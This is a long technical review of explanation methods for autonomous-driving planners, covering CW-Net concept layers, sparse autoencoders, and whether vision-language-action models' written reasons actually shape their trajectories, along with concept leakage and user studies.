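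To explain a driver's behaviour, Echterhoff and colleagues looked at which concepts scored highest at different distances. When the gap was under 10 metres, the top concepts included "cars in the front lane". Above 50 metres, they included "a clear view" and "at night". The method is intended for driver assistance. If the driver suddenly keeps a shorter gap and the concepts change at the same time, another car may have cut in, but if the concepts stay the same, the driver may now prefer a shorter gap. They also suggest showing an explanation when the Longformer's attention (the weight it gives to each frame) changes abruptly, as it did when a trailer came into view.

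Three people judged the top three concepts for each of 50 clips per dataset. All three concepts were right in 23 per cent of the judgements for the city and 19 per cent for the highway. If partly correct answers are included, a displayed concept was right about 58 per cent of the time in the city and 52 per cent on the highway. These judgements don't show whether the concepts affected the prediction, which the team leaves for future work to test by changing the concepts' values.

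### Directions inside forecasting networks

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, did make changes of this kind, inside networks that use past movements, a map and the state of traffic lights to forecast how road users will move. HiVT, the scene encoder in CW-Net's planner, is also such a network, but they studied three others. They sorted the movements into named classes by speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user, mostly with numerical thresholds, so they needed no human labels.

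They first fitted probes. In one network, trained on data from Waymo, a probe identified the speed class with 94.5 per cent accuracy. That is unsurprising, since the past speed is part of the input. They then collected internal states for slow and for fast road users and extracted the main direction v in which the two groups differ. While the network was making a forecast, they added a multiple of this direction to its state h:

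h′ = h + τv

After v was refined with a sparse autoencoder, τ = −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50 per cent, and other values of τ changed it almost proportionally. In one example, a higher speed also changed the forecast route so that it still fitted the lanes. So the forecasts depend on this direction, which a probe alone could not have shown.

It is less clear that the direction stands only for speed. Before the refinement, its angle to the direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only 10.9 degrees, and the refinement reduced it to 7.8 degrees. Adding "faster" therefore also adds almost the same amount of "vehicle rather than pedestrian". Vehicles are usually faster than pedestrians, so the network gains little by separating the two, but an engineer can't use this vector to test the effect of speed alone.

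To show a practical use for the vector, Taş and Wagner also altered recordings so that everyone drove about half as fast in the seconds to be forecast. This raised the network's average error, measured on the best of six forecasts, to 3.27 metres. Setting τ to −50 reduced the error to 1.17 metres. The vector suited this problem well because the team had created exactly the change it corrects. On a real road, someone would first have to notice that drivers were behaving differently and work out by how much.

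### Features inside camera-based planners

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, searched for concepts in two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, which take in camera images and score candidate trajectories. They inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where each candidate has its own embedding. CW-Net has its concept classifier in almost exactly the same place. The scoring stage uses the embedding rebuilt by the autoencoder, so the decision depends on the autoencoder's features. To name a feature, they looked at the scenes in which it was strongest. Some features responded to a car ahead, others to intersections or straight roads.

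Their most useful distinction is between activation, which measures how strongly a feature is present, and attribution, which estimates how much it raised or lowered a candidate trajectory's score. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it lowered the score of the trajectory the planner chose, which went straight. CW-Net's display shows only activations, so a driver who saw "left-turn marking 90%" couldn't tell that the marking counted against the chosen trajectory.

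Motzkus and Bernhard then replaced individual features with their average values and recomputed the scores. GTRS gives each candidate separate scores for requirements such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. The "car ahead" features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores of candidates that would hit the car, as they should. But they also affected the traffic-light score, probably because cars so often queue at red lights. A planner that relies partly on the car in front to score traffic-light compliance might misjudge a red light with no car ahead. The same kind of analysis showed that removing iPad's rear camera left the model's features unchanged, so the network apparently does not use that camera.

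They report that switching off features linked to errors improved collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance without retraining. GTRS scored higher on their driving benchmark with more features, from 0.497 with 256 to as much as 0.552 with 1,024, but the larger autoencoders spread simple facts such as the car's speed over several features, which makes the features harder to name.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner that uses one front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route command to propose and score 50 trajectories. Their autoencoder's features fell into four groups, from which they could tell with 98.3 per cent accuracy whether the route went left, right or straight on. The planner receives the route command as an input, so this result mainly shows that the autoencoder preserved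 the command. About two thirds of the variation in the features came from the route and past motion alone.

The image edits by Gagvani and colleagues are better evidence. The team changed a green traffic light to red in the picture, keeping the motion and route the same, and the planner switched from driving on to stopping. Several features also changed, so the team amplified them one at a time to check whether they caused the braking. This changed braking in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give about 50. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited image and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. The planner responds to red lights, but most of the features that change with the light are poor explanations of why it brakes. The tests were also limited to open-loop driving.

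### Answering questions and writing reasons

Language models offer a much larger vocabulary. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark from the British self-driving company Wayve in which a model watches a short driving video and answers questions about it. According to *V3LMA* (2025), the benchmark has about 28,000 video clips from central London with 419,000 question-answer pairs. A second network, Lingo-Judge, grades the answers, and its grades correlate at 0.95 with human ratings.

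A high grade on LingoQA means that people would probably accept the model's answer. If a video shows a car stopping and the question is why, a model can answer "because the light is red" by looking at the light, as any passenger could. LingoQA therefore tests how well a model understands traffic, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is faithful to the planner that stopped the car.

A vision-language-action model produces both the words and the driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, navigation instructions. It first writes a short reason, such as that it will nudge left because a parked truck blocks the right side of the lane. Then it produces a trajectory of 64 points at intervals of a tenth of a second. Each part of the sequence

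[images, motion, reasoning, trajectory]

can depend on everything before it. The trajectory can thus use the reasoning, but it can also use the images directly, so the images act as a residual path around the text.

To avoid vague reasons such as "be cautious", NVIDIA gave its labellers a fixed list of 15 driving decisions, including yielding, changing lanes and stopping at a red light. Labellers could name anything visible as a cause, provided that it influenced the decision and appeared before the car acted. The second condition matters because people who label a whole video tend to mention events the driver could not yet have seen. After learning from these examples, the model was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good reasons, agreement between reasons and actions, and good trajectories.

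NVIDIA reports that its model plans up to 12 per cent better in difficult cases than a version that produces only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. But better driving does not show that the car follows its written reasons, because a model can benefit from learning reasons that it doesn't use, as Koh and colleagues' bird classifier did. NVIDIA also reports 37 per cent better agreement between reasons and actions, but the two can agree only because both come from the same images.

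### Changing the text to see whether the car drives differently

In some models, the text can't affect the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs that compute the text and the trajectory separately from shared visual features. It warns that the text may then only justify the action afterwards.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the written reasoning affects the trajectory in models that write the reasoning first. They kept the images the same, edited the model's reasoning, and let the model produce a new trajectory. For example, they changed "stop to yield to the pedestrian" to a statement that the path was clear. Because any change of wording can shift the trajectory slightly, they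 also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. If a false reason moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images.

The table gives the average shift of the trajectory in metres. The figures for ORION come from a different set of recordings.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
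|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with false text did. In both, replacing the words with rows of dots had an effect nearly as large as deleting them, or slightly larger. The models seem to depend on having words where the reasoning normally goes, but the meaning of those words matters little.

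False reasons changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, but deleting the reason made no more difference than paraphrasing it. The simplest explanation is that the reason can influence the path, but in ordinary scenes the model can usually produce the same path from the images alone.

Even false reasons have little effect. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote Alpamayo-1.5's decisions, its endpoint moved by about 2 metres on average. By comparison, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 60 metres in six seconds if it drives on, but stops after 25 metres if it brakes gently at 2 m/s². A model that fully followed a rewritten decision to stop would therefore end up 35 metres short of its original endpoint. Many of the edits concerned smaller manoeuvres than a full stop, but the model can't have followed the rewritten text very often.

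A model that checks its written reasons against the images can be safer, because it can still stop for a pedestrian after wrongly writing that the road is clear. CW-Net's main version has no such protection when its concept classifier misses a pedestrian. But a model that checks its reasons will sometimes overrule them, and then the displayed reason is wrong about why the car acted.

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's stated direction with the side on which its trajectory ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. The test probably underrates the Alpamayo models. Their written reasons often describe nudges, which NVIDIA defines as brief or temporary shifts around an obstacle. A car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds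 later, and if the road bends right, its trajectory will end on the right. It would be fairer to compare the car's position with the lane centre while it passes the obstacle.

The team then erased from the images the object that the model had named as its reason, in between 104 and 164 cases for each of three models. None of the new reasons referred to the missing object as if it were still there, so the text does respond to the scene. The trajectory did not always change to match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a truck and, after the edit, wrote that it would nudge left, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

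They say the Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained without reinforcement learning, while NVIDIA's paper describes a model trained with it. The public version may well differ from the one in the paper. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the model's reasons and actions agree, so the version in the paper could do better.

A written reason can also name the wrong cause. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked on the right. The car proceeds because of the light. The pedestrian doesn't affect it yet but soon could, and the van is irrelevant. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) has 7,285 questions that test whether models can tell such roles apart. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. General vision-language models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower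 after further training for driving.

Chembu and colleagues also asked the models for the trajectory they would drive if something in the scene were different. Models that answered more questions correctly did not produce better trajectories. The study tested so few models that it could have missed a moderate relationship, and its reference trajectories came from software instead of real driving. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a driving model by how well it answers questions about traffic.

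Developers can train models to depend more on their text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes a reward for reasoning that makes the model more confident in its own trajectory:

r = tanh(α [log p(trajectory | images, reasoning) − log p(trajectory | images)])

If the reasoning raises the probability of the trajectory from 0.2 to 0.4 and α is 1, the reward is 0.6. If it leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is 0. This reward should strengthen the connection between text and path, but it doesn't make the stated cause true. For example, "I will turn left because the sky is blue" could earn a high reward because it mentions the turn. A better training method would also change the stated cause in the images and reward the model only if its path changed accordingly.

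### Vocabulary, labels, speed and evidence

| Approach | Vocabulary | Labels | Speed | Evidence that the output depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net, main version | 8 or 10 fixed concepts | Needed for the training scenes | Values are ready with the decision | The design computes the decision only from the concepts |
| Video concepts (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 643 sentences | None | 0.1 s for the model, longer with data processing | The concepts share the prediction with sensor history, and nobody has tested their effect by changing them |
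| Directions in forecasting networks (Taş and Wagner) | A few classes of movement | Mostly from numerical thresholds | Almost no extra time | Adding the direction changes the forecast as expected |
| Sparse autoencoders on planners | Hundreds of patterns | None, but people name the patterns afterwards | One small extra network | Changing features changes scores or braking, though often only weakly |
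| Written reasons | Open | Written reasons for many clips | 99 ms in Alpamayo-R1, including the trajectory | False text moves the path slightly, and some models mostly ignore its meaning |

The approaches with larger vocabularies mostly have weaker evidence because language leaves out details needed for driving. A sentence such as "slow down for the cyclist" can name an unusual hazard, but it doesn't specify how sharply the lane bends or how hard to brake, so a car couldn't stay on the road using the sentence alone. Designers therefore let the model plan the trajectory directly from the images too, which means the trajectory may not depend on the sentence. CW-Net avoids this by having a separate generator propose drivable paths, so its concepts are needed only for choosing between them.

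The need for speed also limits the length of written reasons. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that long reasoning takes too much time for real-time driving. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds with very brief text. A car at 10 metres per second travels about a metre in that time, which is acceptable, but several paragraphs of reasoning would take much longer.

### Whether CW-Net works on end-to-end models

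Kenny and colleagues expect CW-Net to extend to end-to-end models, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a demonstration. Motzkus and Bernhard come closest. They showed that an end-to-end planner can still produce usable trajectories when its decision passes through a layer of a few hundred features. However, those features are not named in advance, and ten named concepts would carry far less information.

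The conversion looks feasible for planners that score candidates, such as GTRS. Engineers could train a concept classifier on each candidate's embedding and a new scoring layer on the classifier's output, as Kenny and colleagues did. They would need object lists only for the training data, not while the car is driving, and datasets such as nuScenes already contain the positions of surrounding vehicles and pedestrians.

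Alpamayo-R1 would be much harder to adapt because it generates a path directly and has no scoring layer to replace. It describes each path by 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures. Ten concept values can't determine those 128 numbers, and two roads that bend differently could easily have the same concept values. Engineers would have to add a set of candidate paths for the concepts to choose from, or let other information bypass the concepts.

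The parallel version of CW-Net would be simpler to transfer, since it only reads embeddings and doesn't affect the driving. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) already applies probes throughout vision-language models, which can help locate the stage where a concept is lost. A driver could then see a value for "close to cyclist" next to Alpamayo's written reason. If the two disagreed, the driver would have good reason to pay attention, though neither would prove what made the car brake.

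## Whether a displayed concept is the reason for a decision

In the main version of CW-Net, the network's structure should be enough to establish what made the car brake. Kenny and colleagues argue that because the reward layer R′ computes every candidate's reward from c, the output of the concept classifier, "the final decisions are based solely on these concept assignments". They conclude that the assignments are a causally faithful explanation. Kenny told MIT News that this faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

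Two candidates with the same concept values c get the same reward, and a fact about the road can affect the choice only if it changes c for at least one candidate. Neither a probe nor Alpamayo-R1's written reasons can guarantee this. But the guarantee covers all the values of all the candidates together. With 146 candidates and 10 concepts, there are 1,460 values, and the screen shows 10 of them. "The car stopped because it was approaching a stopped vehicle" is a much stronger claim. It is true only if the value of that one concept made the difference between stopping and driving on, and did so by carrying the information that the concept's name describes.

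### High values and large contributions

The simplest possible reward layer multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results. The reward for stopping then exceeds the reward for driving on by

Σ wₖ (cₖ for stopping − cₖ for driving on),

where the sum runs over the concepts. Concepts with equal values for both candidates cancel out. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Concept | Value for stopping (on the screen) | Value for driving on | Weight | Contribution to the stop |
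|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERSECTION | 95% | 95% | 3 | 0 |
| SLOW | 70% | 20% | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| CLOSE | 40% | 55% | −4 | +0.60 |

The contributions add up to 0.35, so the car stops. It stops because driving on would bring it closer to another vehicle, but CLOSE has the lowest percentage of the three. A driver looking at the screen would probably think it stopped for the intersection, which had no effect.

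CW-Net's R′ is a multilayer network, so concepts can also interact, as "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) did with STOPPED in the earlier example with three candidates. This interaction makes the credit harder to divide. Suppose R′ gives a candidate a bonus of 1 only if CLOSE and SLOW are both high. If CLOSE is raised first, the bonus appears only when SLOW is raised, so SLOW seems to produce all of it. If SLOW is raised first, CLOSE seems to produce it. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each concept's contribution over all the orders, which gives each concept half the credit.

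Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, used this kind of averaging to measure what CW-Net's concepts contribute. Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net work, is a co-author. The team wrapped CW-Net around two simpler controllers instead of testing Motional's planner. One controller flies a simulated aircraft behind a leading aircraft, and the other drives a car in a racing game.

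Four concepts, in two opposed pairs, describe the aircraft. It is in either "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit" (two ways of following the other aircraft), and it either climbs or dives. Rountree and colleagues took the concept values from moments when the aircraft was climbing in lead pursuit and replaced them step by step with values from similar moments when it was diving in lead pursuit. At each step they recorded how far the controls moved. Lag pursuit is absent in both situations, so its value should stay low and have no effect on the controls.

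For an aircraft climbing in lead pursuit, however, the lag value had the largest effect of the four, at 41.0 per cent of the total. Across all the combinations, the concepts that were present accounted for only 50.0 per cent. In the racing game, exactly one of the concepts "left", "right" and "straight" is present at any time, and it accounted for 33.1 per cent. Both shares are what we would expect if a concept's influence did not depend on whether it was present. CW-Net identified the concepts correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, so poor recognition was not the cause.

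The concept bottleneck that Rountree and colleagues tested on bird photos did no better, with 41.6 per cent of the effect coming from attributes that were present. They measured this more simply, by setting each attribute to "absent" in turn. Attributes already labelled absent should then have hardly any effect, but there are many of them, so their small effects add up.

These results contradict the natural reading of the display, that the concept with the highest percentage is the reason for the decision. They are still consistent with the wiring argument, since the controls depended only on c. Motional's planner might do better because it ranks candidates instead of computing the controls directly, but I would not count on it.

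Its concept values are far less accurate to begin with, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for it.

Kenny and colleagues support the role of ASV with road tests, in which the car tended to slow down when ASV rose above 0.5. When the crew repeated the traffic-cone run without the cone, ASV and the car's speed followed almost the same course. The distances between the two runs were 1.12 for ASV and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation at that spot, but a trajectory that brakes may itself raise ASV, so the result doesn't show that ASV caused the braking.

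### How a value can carry unnamed information

Even a concept that decides the outcome may do so with information its name doesn't cover. Suppose the original planner stops for traffic cones, which are not on CW-Net's list. In two recorded scenes the car passes a parked van at a distance of 2.5 metres, and the only difference is that a cone stands ahead in one of them. CLOSE applies in both. The classifier C gives it 0.81 without the cone and 0.83 with the cone, and R′ has learned to prefer driving on over stopping by

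100 × (0.82 − CLOSE).

The result is +1 without the cone and −1 with it, so the car drives on in the first scene and stops in the second. When it stops, the screen shows "close to another vehicle 83%", and the driver concludes that the car stopped because of the van. R′ did compute the decision from CLOSE, as the wiring guarantees, but the cone changed the decision from driving on to stopping.

Training does little to prevent this. If C gave 0.82 in both scenes, the average concept loss would fall by less than 0.0001, but R′ could no longer distinguish the scenes. With only these two candidates, the average choice loss would then rise from 0.31 to 0.69. Training therefore favors learning the difference of two percentage points, even though no driver would notice it.

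Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage with concepts unrelated to the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then predicted from the two concept values whether each digit was odd or even. Since the correct answer for both concepts was no for every image, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. A concept value also reflects how far an image is from counting as a 4 or a 5, and that distance differs between, say, a 3 and an 8.

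Earlier in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues' *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* attributed leakage to joint training and suggested training the concepts without reference to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concepts that way in their experiment with the digits, and the concept values still leaked information. CW-Net trains C and R′ jointly, so it has both the leakage attributed to joint training and the leakage that occurs without it.

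A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and set the task of predicting whether at least two were positive. A network given only the signs of the first two can answer when they agree but has to guess when they don't, which gives a score of 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained bottleneck with exactly those two concepts scored 0.999. Its two concept values also carried information about the third number, and either value alone predicted that number's sign with a score of about 0.75. In CW-Net, information about anything the black-box planner responds to but the concept list omits could leak into the concept values in the same way.

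The screen may also hide differences much larger than two percentage points. Kenny and colleagues' preprint defines c as a list of logits, the unbounded scores that a network later converts into probabilities. Its diagram shows c going separately to R′ and to the part that prepares the display, so R′ probably works with logits, while people see percentages. Logits of −5 and −9 correspond to 0.7 and 0.01 per cent, so a display would show both as less than 1 per cent. If R′ gave the concept a weight of 0.5, this difference would change the reward by 2 points, enough to make one candidate about seven times as probable as the other.

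A BIKE value below 1 per cent, as in the cyclist test, therefore doesn't prove by itself that BIKE didn't influence the car's path.

### How ten values can choose among 146 candidates

It is an open question how so few values, many of them wrong, can reproduce the black-box planner's choices. The preprint reports a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95, which is most likely the share of scenes in which CW-Net picks the same trajectory as the black-box planner.

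Yes-or-no answers would leave too many ties. A candidate can turn left, turn right or go straight, and it can stop, go slowly or do neither. Each of these nine combinations has, on average, about 16 of the 146 candidates, so R′ has to use the fractions to choose among them.

A fractional score can legitimately express degrees of a concept. If a candidate that brakes firmly gets 0.8 for STOP and one that brakes gently gets 0.4, most people would accept that difference as part of the name's meaning. But the same scores could also encode how close each candidate comes to a pedestrian.

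The racing game suggests that the second possibility is plausible. The car needs continuous steering, throttle and braking, but yes-or-no answers for "left", "right" and "straight" allow only three settings, too few for bends of different sharpness. Yet CW-Net reproduced the expert's controls with a mean squared error of 0.0015. Rountree and colleagues' own network, designed so that each concept carries mainly its own effect, had an error of 0.0419, about 28 times as large. Both cars could complete the track. CW-Net probably copied the expert so closely because its three concept values carried much more information than their names indicate. The two networks also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

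Kenny and colleagues generally respond to such limits by proposing to develop the method further. MIT News mentions covering more concepts and trying other designs and training methods. With a longer list of concepts, the existing values would carry less information that their names don't describe. But a longer list would also create more channels for leakage, which grew with the number of concepts when Mahinpei and colleagues used random, meaningless ones.

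### Measuring leakage and reducing it

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define one score for leakage between the concepts and the task and another for leakage between concepts. The experiment with three numbers shows both kinds of leakage. The bottleneck's 0.999 instead of 0.875 is leakage between the concepts and the task, and a value for the first number that predicts the sign of the third is leakage between concepts. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) propose a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, after observing that a transparent model can still base its decisions on irrelevant information.

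Rountree and colleagues try to prevent the problem with a redesigned network, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net). It can represent each concept by a list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single value. The vector's length expresses whether the concept is present, and its direction expresses how. A vector of length zero adds nothing to the output. Extra training losses pursue three aims:

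- *Sufficiency*: the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the expert's output.
- *Independence*: the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total effect, without interactions.
- *Necessity*: replacing an absent concept with a version in which it is present should leave the output unchanged.

In CCW-Net, the concepts that were present accounted for 94.5 per cent of the effect in the aircraft and 89.8 per cent in the racing game. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, since the same network reached 88.1 per cent in the aircraft and 87.5 per cent in the game without the extra losses.

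The necessity aim looks wrong for a car in traffic. If PEDESTRIAN is absent and an engineer switches it to present, the car should brake, but a network that fully met this aim would drive on. The aim does less harm in tests where the concepts describe the current manoeuvre, but applying it to hazards would weaken the connection between a hazard concept and the car's response, which a safety driver needs.

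Vectors also bring back part of the original difficulty. The aircraft version uses a vector of 16 numbers for each concept, and a screen that showed only the vector's length would omit its direction, which also affects the output. Parisini and colleagues found strong evidence of substantial leakage in concept embedding models, which also use vectors, regardless of the settings they chose. CCW-Net's 94.5 per cent shows that the right vectors influence the output, but not that they contain only what their names describe.

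Incorrect labels can do damage that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. In a separate series of aircraft runs, Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the labels. The share of the effect from concepts that were present fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, while concept accuracy hardly changed (from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent). A company that labels its driving data with approximate rules could have the same problem and see nothing unusual in its validation scores.

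### Whether the unit matches its name

According to Kenny and colleagues, training each unit on its own label means that CW-Net "assigns a unique interpretable concept to each unit". This gives each unit a name, but the unit may respond to something that tends to occur alongside the named concept. For example, vehicles often stand still at junctions, so a unit trained on "approaching stopped vehicle" could do fairly well by responding to junctions. An average precision of 23 per cent is low enough to be consistent with this kind of substitution.

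*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* requires a faithful explanation to use concepts that the network detects properly and whose values carry no information beyond their intended meaning. This is stricter than Kenny and colleagues' definition, under which a wrong value can still be a faithful explanation. Their definition makes sense for an isolated mistake, such as when a unit that usually recognises stopped vehicles once indicates one on an empty road. But if the unit is wrong most of the time it indicates a stopped vehicle, it is doubtful that "stopped vehicle" is the right name for what it represents.

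An engineer can check whether ASV is named correctly by editing the object list of a recorded scene. If she gives the stopped van a speed of 5 metres per second and changes nothing else, ASV should fall. If she replaces the van with a stopped bus, or moves the whole encounter away from the junction, ASV should stay high. If ASV depends on the junction instead, its name is wrong, even if it strongly influences the car.

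Even a correctly named concept doesn't explain why its value is high or low. Kenny and colleagues accept this limit for high values, and their discussion of BIKE illustrates it for low ones. They trace the failure to missing input features in one place and suggest in another that the training data had too few cyclists or that the focal loss was ineffective, but all three faults would have looked the same on the screen.

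### Decisions outside the concept layer

Tomov writes that the vehicle's final decision-making system acts only on the concepts. That describes the reward layer, but not the trajectory generator that runs before it or the backup systems that run after it. The backup systems stopped the car for the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues trace the fourth event, which they left out of their main results, to the trajectory generator.

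The reasons for CW-Net's decisions may also differ from those of the planner it imitates. Kenny and colleagues call the ASV reading at the traffic cone faithful to "the underlying motion planner". The architecture supports this only if they mean the planner with CW-Net's new layers in place. R and R′ start from the same embeddings, but they can use them differently and still choose the same path most of the time. In the example with the van and the cone, the original planner stops for cones, and CW-Net also stops while the van is there. Without the van, CLOSE might fall to 0.1, and CW-Net would then strongly prefer to drive past the cone, although the original planner would still stop for it.

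The difference between CW-Net and the original planner matters mainly to engineers who want to repair the original. A fault in the shared encoders will affect both networks, but a fault in the original reward layer R may not show up in CW-Net.

The parallel version lacks even the basic guarantee, because R never receives the concept values. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that concept explanations added to a finished network are not always faithful to it. For the parked cars, Kenny and colleagues compared CLOSE with the car's speed across all their tests and found that the relationship accurately predicted when the car would stop and start. But cars generally drive slowly near other vehicles, so CLOSE and speed would be related even if R did not use the distance.

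### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test is to set a concept by hand. In the scene with the van and the cone, lowering CLOSE from 0.83 to 0 puts driving on 82 points ahead of stopping in CW-Net's scoring, which proves that the decision depended on CLOSE. The van did not cause the stop, but the result would seem to confirm that it did, because the test can't separate what the concept's name describes from other information in its value.

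Such a test can also create combinations that were absent from R′'s training data, such as a candidate that counts as both stopped and fast. Rountree and colleagues reduce this risk by taking values from similar recorded moments and exchanging opposed concepts together. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes networks that arrange concepts in a causal structure, so that changing one concept can change those that depend on it. It reports that these networks respond better to interventions.

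Rounding the values to yes or no removes the hidden signal in the example. CLOSE becomes 1 in both scenes, so CW-Net's scores favor stopping by 18 points both times. For the real planner, engineers would have to leave the concepts that describe the trajectory unrounded to avoid ties. They should also retrain R′ on the rounded values to make the test fair. If CW-Net then copied the original much less well, the fractions must have carried important information. If it still copied the original well, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about the data.

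Removing a concept gives different information depending on whether the engineers retrain the network. If they fix PEDESTRIAN at its average value and the choices don't change, the current R′ wasn't relying on it in those scenes. If they retrain without PEDESTRIAN and the choices still don't change, other concepts may have taken over its information. Rountree and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed one of the four aircraft concepts. The remaining concepts then accounted for 79.9 to 94.6 per cent of the effect, down from 97.3.

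A stricter test would replace the whole list of concepts. Engineers could train CW-Net on ten concepts unrelated to driving, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with the missing digits, and measure how often it still picks the original planner's trajectory. If it did so in 90 per cent of scenes, the 94 to 95 per cent achieved with the real list would be little evidence that its decisions depend on the named concepts.

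They could also give R′ an extra unnamed value. If CW-Net then copied the planner much better, the list left out something the planner uses. If the improvement was small, the listed values already carried nearly everything R′ needed, whether or not their names described it. The extra value won't necessarily collect all the unnamed information and keep it out of the other values. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with the three numbers, the extra value didn't consistently represent the missing number, and it sometimes contained information about the two named ones.

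To find out what on the road caused a stop, engineers have to change the scene or a recording of it. Deleting the cone from the object list lowers CLOSE only from 0.83 to 0.81, yet the car drives on, although the van is still there. Deleting the van instead of the cone shows whether CW-Net and the original planner still agree. With recordings, engineers could repeat the test for every object near every unexpected stop and count how often the displayed concept with the highest value matched the object whose removal let the car drive on.

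## Whether the explanations help people predict the car

A label that names the true cause of a stop helps a driver only if it lets her better predict what the car will do next. Kenny and colleagues tested this in online studies, where people judged or predicted the car's behaviour with and without the concepts. The results favour CW-Net, but participants were answering questions at a computer rather than supervising a moving car, and some of the questions were easier than they look.

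### What a study can measure

Suppose a car stops for a cyclist and a researcher wants to know whether the display helped the person behind the wheel. She could measure several things, each with its own weakness:

| Outcome | What the researcher records | Why a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether people accept a statement about why the car stopped | They may only be repeating what the screen implies |
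| Prediction | Whether they correctly say what the car will do next | The screen may reveal the plan without explaining it |
| Situational awareness | What they have noticed, understood and expect to happen | They may know the road well but misjudge the planner |
| Trust | How far they say they would rely on the car | A reassuring but false message also raises it |
| Takeover performance | How soon and how smoothly they take control | They may take over when the car was coping |
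| Crashes | How often the car hits something | A small study will probably see none |

An explanation that improves one outcome may not improve the next. A passenger who reads "close to cyclist 95%" may trust the car more without predicting its behavior any better, because she already expected it to stop. A driver may correctly predict that the car will brake too late and still react too slowly.

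CNA, a US research organisation that works mainly on defence, describes situational awareness as the result of perceiving and comprehending events in one's environment, which then allows reasonable projections. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley similarly divides it into three levels. For the cyclist, these would be seeing her, understanding that she is about to cross the car's path, and expecting a collision in three seconds unless the car brakes. Researchers often test it by pausing a drive and asking people what is around the car and what will happen next.

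*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) used Endsley's levels to design its explanations. It showed 340 people with US driving licences explanations at one of the three levels, either as text or as text with a voice. CW-Net's percentages don't fit neatly into these levels. "Close to cyclist" sounds like the lowest level, a fact about the road that the driver can see for herself, but the useful information is whether the planner is taking the cyclist into account. Testing only what drivers know about their surroundings would miss what CW-Net is supposed to add.

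### Ratings of a mistaken belief

For the 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues asked 120 people about the stops on the test track. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the safety driver's mistaken belief, for example that the car had stopped because it detected the cyclist. The average rating was 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 with a generic explanation.

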